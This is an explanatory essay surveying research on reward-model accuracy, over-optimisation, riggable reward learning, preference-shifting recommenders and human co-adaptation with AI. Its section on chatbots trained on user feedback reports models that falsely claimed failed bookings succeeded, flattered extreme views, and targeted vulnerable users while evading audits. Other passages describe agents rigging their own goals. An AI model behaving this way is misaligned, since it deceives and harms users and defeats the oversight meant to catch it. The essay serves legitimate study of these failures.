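*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's accuracy was a good guide to its performance in best-of-N sampling. The study used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. Choosing among 16 answers is fairly mild optimisation, as the table suggests, and it does not change the language model.

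The benchmark was much less informative when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model. It could identify some poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they had a different starting model from the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a successful reward model instead of using the model itself.

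A reward model's accuracy also doesn't determine how quickly it can train a system. Training makes answers that score above average more likely, and it works faster when the scores are far apart. A reward model that gives two answers 0.50 and 0.51 may rank them correctly but train the system very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow for this reason, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast.

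They tested this by training a language model with several reward models, including a perfectly accurate one whose scores they had deliberately compressed into a narrow range. After one pass through the training data, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of −0.51 with a reward model's accuracy on a standard dataset and 0.83 with the spread of its scores. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, so it doesn't show that accuracy usually does harm. With longer training, a less accurate reward model stopped improving true quality sooner and could eventually reduce it.

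Their experiment also shows that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. A reward model fitted only to the standard dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it would be used to train. Reward models with this gap gave a poor training signal and tended to cause over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that more accurate judges often trained worse story writers. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating. In one comparison, the writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell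 to 501, while the other writer peaked at 961.

These ratings came from a larger model rather than from people. Its choices had matched 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, but no one checked whether they matched people's judgments of the stories written after training. The model was also a verdict-only judge trained by the same method as the winning ones, so it may have shared their quirks. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The result is good evidence that ranking judges by accuracy on a fixed test can give a different order from ranking them by the ratings of the writers they train, but weaker evidence that the verdict-only judges produced better stories.

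### When a predictive reward model is enough

A designer can accept some errors in a reward model if the system makes little use of them. In the apology example, choosing among 16 answers raises quality from 0.55 to 0.89 despite the error. Developers training a language model often stop after a few passes through the data, and may penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour.

Some theory supports this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified setting that wrong rewards have little effect over a limited period of training if the system is initially very unlikely to produce the answers that receive them. But for the guarantee to cover longer training, that initial probability must be exponentially smaller. An error can even help, for example when a low score for a mediocre answer stops the system from settling on it. They also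 found that a measure of accuracy that gave more weight to harmful errors usually predicted the trained system's quality better, though sometimes still weakly.

Collecting fresh ratings is another safeguard. If a system begins to apologise constantly, raters will see many apologies and mark them down, and the next reward model can learn from those ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that such retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model during training, using information from inside the language model. Like retraining a forecast, these methods let a designer rely on prediction, because the reward model only has to be accurate about answers close to those the system now gives.

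Fresh ratings help only if raters can recognise bad answers. If they mistake confidence for knowledge, each new round of ratings will repeat the error, even if the reward model predicts those ratings accurately.

### Finding the causes of a rating

The goal of causal reward modelling is to distinguish the features of an answer that make people rate it highly from those that merely accompany high ratings. For example, the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer long answers to concise ones and that reward models can pick up this bias. But long answers may also contain more information, so ordinary ratings don't show whether people are responding to the length or the information.

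A designer could pad some answers with sentences that add no information, then ask raters to compare each one with the original. If raters chose the padded version half the time, padding would have no average effect on their choices, and a reward model that consistently favoured padded answers would be wrong. Adding these pairs to the training data could correct the error before a system learned to exploit it.

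*R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that explain their verdicts, offers indirect evidence that it matters why a reward model prefers an answer. On one benchmark, the share of correct verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the systems the models were used to train, while a score that also took the models' reasoning into account correlated at 0.95. However, the share of correct verdicts ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation more likely.

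If raters in the padding experiment chose the longer version 60% of the time, length would be a cause of high ratings, and an accurate causal model of their choices would include it. The designer would still have to decide whether the raters wanted longer answers or had mistaken length for substance. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, that requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. Raters who had to use the answers, say to find their way to a meeting, might soon stop rewarding padding. Career advice would be harder to rate usefully this way, because the results might take years to appear.

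## When the learner's actions change what it is learning

Collecting fresh ratings while a system is in use can correct its reward model, but it also lets the system's behaviour affect the ratings. An assistant that asks a leading question will get different answers from one that asks a neutral question, and a year of its recommendations may change what its user likes. This loop resembles performative prediction, except that the outcome the system changes is its own goal. If some goals are easier to achieve, the system can raise its score by moving people towards them.

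### A leading question

Suppose an assistant books holidays. Half of its users want a week at a resort, which is easy to arrange and scores 10. The other half want a rail tour, which scores only 4 because some connections always go wrong. The wrong kind of holiday is worth 0 to the user. The assistant asks each user which holiday she wants and treats her answer as final.

It can ask neutrally, or it can mention that most people find the resort more relaxing and offer to book it. Everyone who wanted the resort accepts this offer, and so do 80% of those who wanted the tour.

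| Question | Share choosing the resort | Average score, judged by answers | Average value, judged by what users wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 90% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4 |

An assistant that maximises its score will ask the leading question. Its predictions of what users will say are correct, and every user gets the holiday she agreed to, so no test of fit would reveal a problem. Better predictions would only help it find more persuasive wording.

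The designer could instead have the assistant treat each answer as evidence of what the user wanted before the assistant spoke. The probability that someone who accepts the leading offer already wanted the resort is only 0.5/0.9 = 56%. The assistant would then value the leading question at 5.4 and the neutral one at 7, so it would choose the neutral one. But this works only if the assistant's model of the user correctly describes how wording sways people. If the designer assumes that wording makes no difference, the assistant will treat the two questions as equally informative and use the leading one whenever it is even slightly quicker.

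### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, define the problem for any agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. In their terms, a learning process is a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability, based on the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines the reward function and the agent's actions can only help to reveal it:

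P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

where the sum covers every environment the agent might be in. The history appears only in the last factor, which is ordinary learning about the world.

A weaker condition is that the agent's choice of actions doesn't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. A process is unriggable if it meets this condition and riggable if it doesn't. The holiday assistant's process is riggable if it treats answers as final, because the leading question raises the probability of the resort from 50% to 90%.

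Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking would give the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right, the child still asks her because 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would have scored one point more under either reward function. They prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a guaranteed loss of this kind.

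An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then plays to lose.

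The researchers also ran simulations on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step lowers the score by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first career a parent names, and gives each career equal weight if it asks neither parent. A second agent takes the right career to be the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. The true scores in the table also use the mother's answer.

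| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

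In the first two rows, the agents have learned what the parents will say. In one case, the standard agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it can predict, and in the other it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. The learning process in the third row is unriggable but influenceable, and the agent picks its adviser for convenience.

The second agent's method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. Doing so gains it nothing if its instructions refer instead to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

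This protection has several drawbacks. The agent has to estimate an answer that nobody may ever give, and its designers have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply. They also have to fix the learning process in advance, since a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who rely on fresh ratings to catch mistakes would lose much of that safeguard. An uninfluenceable assistant may also ignore good reasons for a change of mind. Suppose a user prefers the rail tour to the resort only because the assistant told her that rail tours exist. The assistant may still favor the resort, because she would have chosen it if nobody had switched the assistant on.

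### Eight ways to score a changing person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that there is one correct reward function to find. In its model, a person's reward function depends on her preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time, and the system's actions can change all of these. If her earlier and later reward functions favour different plans, the designer has to decide which should count.

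Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Seeing conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him at first, but 100 each time once he believes them. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0 and that the system plans three days ahead. The table shows how each of the eight objectives they compare applies to Bob's case.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Value of three days of theories | What the system does |
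|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| Final | Bob's at the end | 300 | Converts him |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's on each day, but the system may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | Leaves him alone |
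| Myopic | Bob's today, ignoring later days | −100 for the first day | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set he might have; none may prefer inaction | Original Bob objects | Leaves him alone |

Most of the objectives protect Bob, but the same rewards could apply to a woman who is afraid of water. Her first swimming lesson is worth −100 to her, but she comes to enjoy them, and each later one is worth 100. Every objective that protects Bob would also deny her the lessons. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing an example's story, but not its mathematics, can make the same influence seem welcome. A designer therefore can't tell good influence from bad from the rewards alone.

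The protective objectives can also encourage influence in other cases. If Bob starts out as a believer, a system that uses his initial preferences will keep him a believer and convert him back if he changes his mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that uses his initial preferences will push him into that life and keep him there, unhappy. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same mistake, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

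A myopic system ignores the future, so it has no reason to cultivate tastes that would increase its reward later. But it may show clickbait, which attracts attention today and makes users distrust its recommendations tomorrow. A system with a longer planning horizon would take that distrust into account, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. No single horizon removes both problems, because a longer one can give the system a reason to change users' tastes. Under the real-time objective, for example, converting Bob becomes worthwhile only on the third day.

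The constrained and unambiguous objectives avoid more of these failures, but in many of the examples they prevent the system from acting. An assistant that helps only when every possible version of a person would approve is of little use to someone who wants help changing.

Carroll and colleagues argue that current practice is closest to the objectives that permit the most influence. Recommenders that learn from clicks over time roughly maximise real-time reward. Training on ratings resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery or omission has already affected them.

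### Recommenders that change tastes

Crowding-out shows that a policy can change people's motives without anyone intending it. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement may change them because doing so increases engagement.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. The users' tastes drifted towards those that their recommendations made easier to satisfy. Users also chose more predictably when their tastes were in some parts of the circle, so a system could increase engagement by shifting their tastes there.

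The researchers trained a myopic recommender and one that used reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a version of each with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. These versions gave equal weight to engagement, to how well items suited users' initial tastes, and to how well they suited the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations.

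| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by recommending items that its users would have considered worthless given their original tastes. The penalty removed most of the shift but reduced engagement by 30%. The penalised systems scored high in the last two columns partly because the researchers trained them to raise those scores.

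These results come from systems trained and scored using the true rules for how users' tastes change, but no real platform knows those rules. A further test therefore used a model of users fitted only to their past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-term system above the unpenalised one, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalised system, giving it 2.05 in the last column when the true figure was −1.09. A platform could use such a model to compare systems and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worst one.

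Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) obtained a similar result with political content in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on, so that its later recommendations would succeed more reliably. They also explain why clicks are poor evidence of a user's interests. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system would record the same clicks for both, but an article on national politics would probably interest only the first.

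Both simulations show that ordinary learning methods can discover manipulation when it improves their performance. The simulations don't show how often manipulation would do so on real platforms, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which it would.

### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a language model trained on human approval probably has an incentive to win that approval by any available means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on positive and negative feedback from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

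Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted it. They couldn't see the failure themselves, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in a second family of models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

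In the therapy conversations, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions, which typically suggested they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Such targeting is hard to detect. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish this chatbot from the original model.

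The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking.

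Language models played all the users, who may therefore be easier to please or mislead than real people. The 2% result weakens this objection, because only a small minority of real users would need to reward bad behaviour. But it does not show that a chatbot could identify that minority as easily from real conversations, where the clues may be fainter.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by Meta of real users of its chatbot. Users can respond to a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

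They then used the reward model to train two new versions, one with a weight of 0.1 on hearts and the other with 0.3. Both kept the weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They randomly assigned users to one of these or to a version with no weight on hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. But both new versions scored lower on the separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. The chatbot became more bubbly, and heavy optimisation could make it repeat affectionate goodbyes. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one.

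The reward model correctly predicted that the new versions would earn more hearts, which was a demanding test of prediction. It is less clear whether users were better off. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But that association comes from ordinary use, in which people may give hearts because they already like the chatbot. As with the hotel's prices and occupancy, it doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately raises the number of hearts. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to get more of the reaction it is trained to seek, but it provides no evidence that users' tastes changed.

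### Comparing the remedies

A penalty on preference shifts targets the shifts directly, regardless of why the system causes them. But it requires a model of how tastes change and a list of acceptable changes. Any improvement missing from the list is treated as harm, so a system that teaches people to enjoy something new may receive the same penalty as one that makes them predictable.

Removing the incentive to influence people requires less knowledge of which changes are good, but a system may still influence them as a side effect. The myopic recommender had no incentive to plan for its users' later tastes, but it shifted them in the same direction as the long-term recommender, though less strongly. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate users in conversations of one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did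 not increase significantly. A short horizon therefore gives little protection when a system can influence the feedback immediately.

A developer can also collect all the ratings and fix the reward model before anyone uses the system, so that users' reactions can't change its goal. Using paid raters helps too because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the system usually has no information about the individual who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. But a fixed reward model keeps its mistakes, like the one that gave high scores to empty apologies, and a fixed record of someone's preferences can lock her into them.

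The choice between these remedies depends partly on how the system could go wrong. If it might make a false claim about a booking, the developer can show raters the booking tool's error message and keep collecting feedback. Better-informed raters may not help if the system gradually changes the user's taste, because the user may come to sincerely approve of the result.

### The search for a neutral baseline

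To claim that a system has shifted someone's preferences, a researcher has to specify what those preferences would otherwise have been. Suppose a listener now spends half her listening time on jazz and would spend 70% on it after a year of random recommendations. A recommender that keeps her at 50% causes no shift relative to her initial tastes, but a 20-point shift relative to the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that moves her to 70% causes a 20-point shift by the first comparison and none by the second.

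Random recommendations are not neutral, because they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. In the 2022 simulation, they moved users away from their initial tastes, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising systems. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used as a baseline the tastes of someone who could examine all the content, but nobody can observe such a person. For a chatbot, "no system" might mean asking a friend, using a rival chatbot or not asking at all, and each could leave the user with different preferences.

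The objection makes it seriously difficult to set a precise penalty, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. The unpenalised long-term recommender did worse than the myopic one by both of the simulation's baselines, so there is some reason to distrust it whichever baseline is right. When the baselines give different results, as they do for the jazz listener, more data on her listening won't show which one to use. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions include preferences about how they themselves change. The listener could then say that she wants to hear more jazz but doesn't want a recommender to make her easier to please. She would have to say so before the recommender had much chance to influence her answer.

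## How people adapt to robots and AI assistants

A user's behaviour can change while her tastes stay the same, because she learns how a machine works and adjusts to it. Engineers call this co-adaptation when the machine also adjusts to her. As her behaviour changes, a human model fitted to her earlier behaviour becomes less accurate, which is called model drift.

### Four changes that look alike

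Suppose a driver used to overrule her navigation assistant on four trips out of ten and now overrules it on one. Refitting the model will lower its forecast to one in ten. But the refitted model won't show what she will do if the assistant's traffic information fails tomorrow, because that depends on why she now overrules it less often.

| What may have changed | Her reason for overruling it less | A test |
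|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Overruling it takes more time than it saves | Make overruling quicker and see whether she goes back to four trips in ten |
| Skill | She no longer remembers the side streets | Have her drive without the assistant |
| Belief about the machine | She thinks its traffic information has improved | Show her its actual record of errors |
| Judgement or taste | She has come to prefer main roads | Offer her two routes that she knows take equally long, with the assistant off |

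She can start overruling the assistant again as soon as it is worthwhile if she has only changed her strategy, but not if she has forgotten the side streets. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation to include changes in people's behaviour and in their mental models, but a log of trips records only the behaviour.

People also improve with practice, whether or not the robot adapts. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* describes a way to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the robot's adaptation. One group works with a robot that never adapts and then with one that does, while another group works with them in the opposite order. Any improvement with the robot that never adapts must come from the person.

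### A robot that insists

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a simple account of how people come to adopt a robot's way of working. For example, a person and a robot might be carrying a table out of a room. They can turn it either way, but only one way leaves the robot facing the door so that its sensors can find the exit. The person starts turning the table the other way.

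The bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that a person follows one of a few plans and infers the robot's plan from its last few moves, because people have limited memory and little time to think. If the two plans differ, the person switches to the robot's plan with probability *α*, called the person's adaptability. Otherwise, the person keeps their own plan.

If *α* is 0.3 for everyone and the robot keeps insisting, the share of people who have switched after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. The table compares this with a population in which half the people never switch and the other half have an *α* of 0.6.

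| Rounds of insisting | Fixed human model | Everyone at 0.3 | Half at 0, half at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 0% | 97% | 50% |

A model fitted before the robot began to insist predicts that nobody will switch. A designer who measured only the first round would know that people adapt, but not whether it was worth insisting further. The robot therefore has to estimate each person's adaptability while working with them. In the mixed population, its estimate of the chance that its partner will never switch starts at 50% and rises to 71% after one refusal, 86% after two and 94% after three, at which point the robot would do better to give way.

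Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 51 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards two bottles. Each participant said which bottle the arm should pick up first. The researchers then scored that bottle at 10 and the other at 11, and subtracted 0.32 from the robot's score for each step of open disagreement. The extra point therefore outweighed three such steps, but not four.

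One version of the robot always went to the better bottle, another followed the participant's wishes, and a third estimated how adaptable she was and insisted only if she seemed likely to switch. With the third version, 9 of 16 participants guided the arm to the better bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed their wishes changed bottles. Practice or boredom can't explain much of the difference, since both groups did the same task three times.

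In the bottle study, participants trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them, and not significantly less than the one that obeyed them. But the researchers told only the two groups with responsive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. People without that warning may have been more annoyed when the robot ignored them. The 2016 study, which had 69 participants according to *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), also found greater trust in an adaptive robot than in one that ignored its partner's adaptability (p = 0.048).

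One bottle was better only because the researchers had decided it was. Participants might have followed a mistaken robot just as readily, and the counts don't show whether they thought the robot knew best or gave up arguing.

### What adaptability depends on

The model treats *α* as fixed throughout the task, so *α* is its structural parameter. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) shows that people's willingness to switch depends on how the robot communicates. In an online version of the table task, 60% of participants adapted to a robot that only moved the table. All of them adapted when it could also give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Telling participants that it thought it knew the best way did not have a similar effect, because many doubted this. The researchers had drawn on earlier studies of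 communication to allow for such a difference, giving each person in their model a separate probability of obeying a command. A designer who had estimated *α* from silent robots would have badly underestimated how many people would follow one that gave commands.

People may also learn something that lasts beyond one disagreement. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a survey of this research, describes a model in which a person's reward function changes as she sees the results of the robot's actions. The robot can then teach her by failing on purpose, for example by letting her see that a certain grip doesn't hold. The model treats this as a change in her reward function, but in this example she learns a fact about grips, and her goal of keeping the bottle upright stays the same.

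*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares two accounts of how people learn the results of a robot's actions. In the first, a person who sees the result of one action may learn the results of all of them. In the second, she learns only about the action she saw. A robot designed around the first account will stop teaching too soon if people learn as the second describes. According to the survey, the second account accurately captured how people's behaviour changed when they cleared a table with a robot.

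### Cars that test other drivers

An automated car also changes the behaviour it has to predict. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) cites two papers by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, from 2016 and 2018, on cars that account for their effects on human drivers when planning. The 2018 paper also covers using those effects to learn about a driver's internal state.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows in simulation why a car might need to do this. Suppose an automated car cruises at 20 metres per second with another driver stuck behind it, unable to go faster. If the car only observes her, it will estimate her preferred speed as 20. Its records, like the mayor's ridership figures at a single fare, lack the variation needed to identify her preference.

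The simulated car instead tests how fast the driver wants to go. If her preferred speed is above a cut-off, such as 23 metres per second, the car approaches the widest gap in the next lane and brakes in front of her, and she moves into the gap. The researchers programmed the drivers' reactions, so the simulation shows that the method can work if people react as assumed. Real drivers who often met such cars might learn to recognise the manoeuvre and overtake earlier, which would make the car's model of them less accurate.

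### People who teach the machine

People may also act differently because they know that a machine is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who just pursues her goal, with a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that will show the robot what her goal is. In the paper's example, a robot may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

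Suppose the robot assigns a 50% chance to the grass being allowed, and then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, the chance falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 33%. If it assumes she is teaching, the chance falls to zero. Wrongly assuming she is teaching therefore makes the robot certain on weak evidence, whereas the opposite mistake only makes it too cautious.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and the robot share a goal, a robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for a literal person. A robot designed for literal people does as well as possible with them, so a robot designed for teachers can't do better. The proof assumes that a person who starts teaching the robot designed for literal people does at least as well as before.

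They then used records of 60 people moving through a simple grid in which coloured tiles were either safe or lost them points. Some participants only tried to score well, while others were asked to teach a learner who would see their moves. The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did. Yet the robot that assumed the teachers were literal identified the safe colours slightly more often, although the difference was not significant. Part of the reason is that people varied, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. But in simulations this variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, which was not enough to explain the result.

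A model that predicts human behavior more accurately can therefore be worse at inferring what people want. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations, which could represent nine guests pointing at things in a kitchen to show a robot what they want to drink.

| | Teapot | Kettle | Coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three guests who want tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six guests who want coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

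Model A matches every row of the table. Model B is right about the tea drinkers but predicts that coffee drinkers point at the kettle two-thirds of the time, when the actual rate is one-third. The robot starts by treating tea and coffee as equally likely. When a guest points at the kettle, model A puts the chance of coffee at 50% and model B puts it at 67%. Two of the three guests who pointed at the kettle wanted coffee, so model B gives the better inference even though it predicts the guests' pointing less accurately.

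Model B does better because its mistake about pointing cancels the robot's mistake about how popular coffee is. If the robot correctly assumed that twice as many guests wanted coffee, model A, which is right about pointing, would give the correct 67%, and model B would overshoot to 80%. So a designer can't choose between models of humans on predictive accuracy alone when another part of the system is wrong.

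### Decoders and their users

A brain-computer interface records a user's brain activity, and a program called a decoder translates it into commands, such as the velocity of a cursor. *Data-Driven Transducer Design and Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces* explains that engineers often fit the decoder to recordings from sessions in which the user gets no feedback on its output. Many also test new decoders on old recordings, according to *Closed-loop motor imagery EEG simulation for brain-computer interfaces*. But a user who can see the cursor reacts to it. If it drifts left, she will try to push it right, and her brain activity may be unlike anything in the recordings.

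Alcolea, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Less is more*, tested how much this matters with 48 people and a simulated interface. Participants wore a glove that tracked their finger movements, and a neural network turned them into artificial brain signals. Each person used one of four decoders over four visits, trying to hit up to 64 targets per visit. Participants averaged 16.7, 25.2 and 36.1 hits with three common decoders, which allow any speed and direction, and 59.4 with a new decoder that chose from nine velocities.

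The new decoder was less accurate than average on the training data because it had too few velocities to reproduce smooth curves. Across all the decoders, accuracy in reproducing the training movements was almost uncorrelated with the number of targets hit (−0.03). A monkey with a real implant also did better with the menu of velocities, succeeding in 61% of trials, compared with 37% with a conventional decoder.

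This is strong evidence that accuracy on recorded data can be a poor guide to performance in use, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence that learning is the reason, because a user could correct a drifting cursor on her first attempt by reacting to what she sees, without having learned anything about the decoder. Participants improved by 1.9 to 5.0 hits per visit, depending on the decoder, but none of the four trends was statistically significant on its own.

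### Rewriting prompts for a better model

People adapt to AI image generators by changing their prompts, the written instructions they give the system. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this in an experiment with 1,893 people in December 2023. Participants had at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture using OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The researchers scored each attempt by its similarity to the target picture.

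The researchers later ran the prompts written for each model through the other model. The table shows the average gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 when given its own users' prompts.

| Prompts written by users of | Pictures by DALL-E 2 | Pictures by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 (not significant) | 0.0164 |

A company that tested DALL-E 3 on its customers' old prompts would have found only about half of the improvement. The other half came from users adapting their prompts to the new model, making them 24% longer on average. The total improvement was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Users were randomly assigned to models, so the difference in prompts can't be due to better writers choosing DALL-E 3. Users probably changed their strategy and also gained some skill as they learned by trial and error how much detail the model could handle.

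A third group used DALL-E 3 while another AI model, GPT-4, silently rewrote their prompts. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain, often because GPT-4 added details or altered the meaning. These changes are especially harmful when the task is to copy a picture, but might not matter to someone who only wants an attractive one.

Better models don't always lead people to put in more effort. Jahani and colleagues describe the quality of a result as 1 − e^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's capability, *s* the user's skill and *x* her effort, which costs her *k* per unit. Her best level of effort is

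*x* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*)

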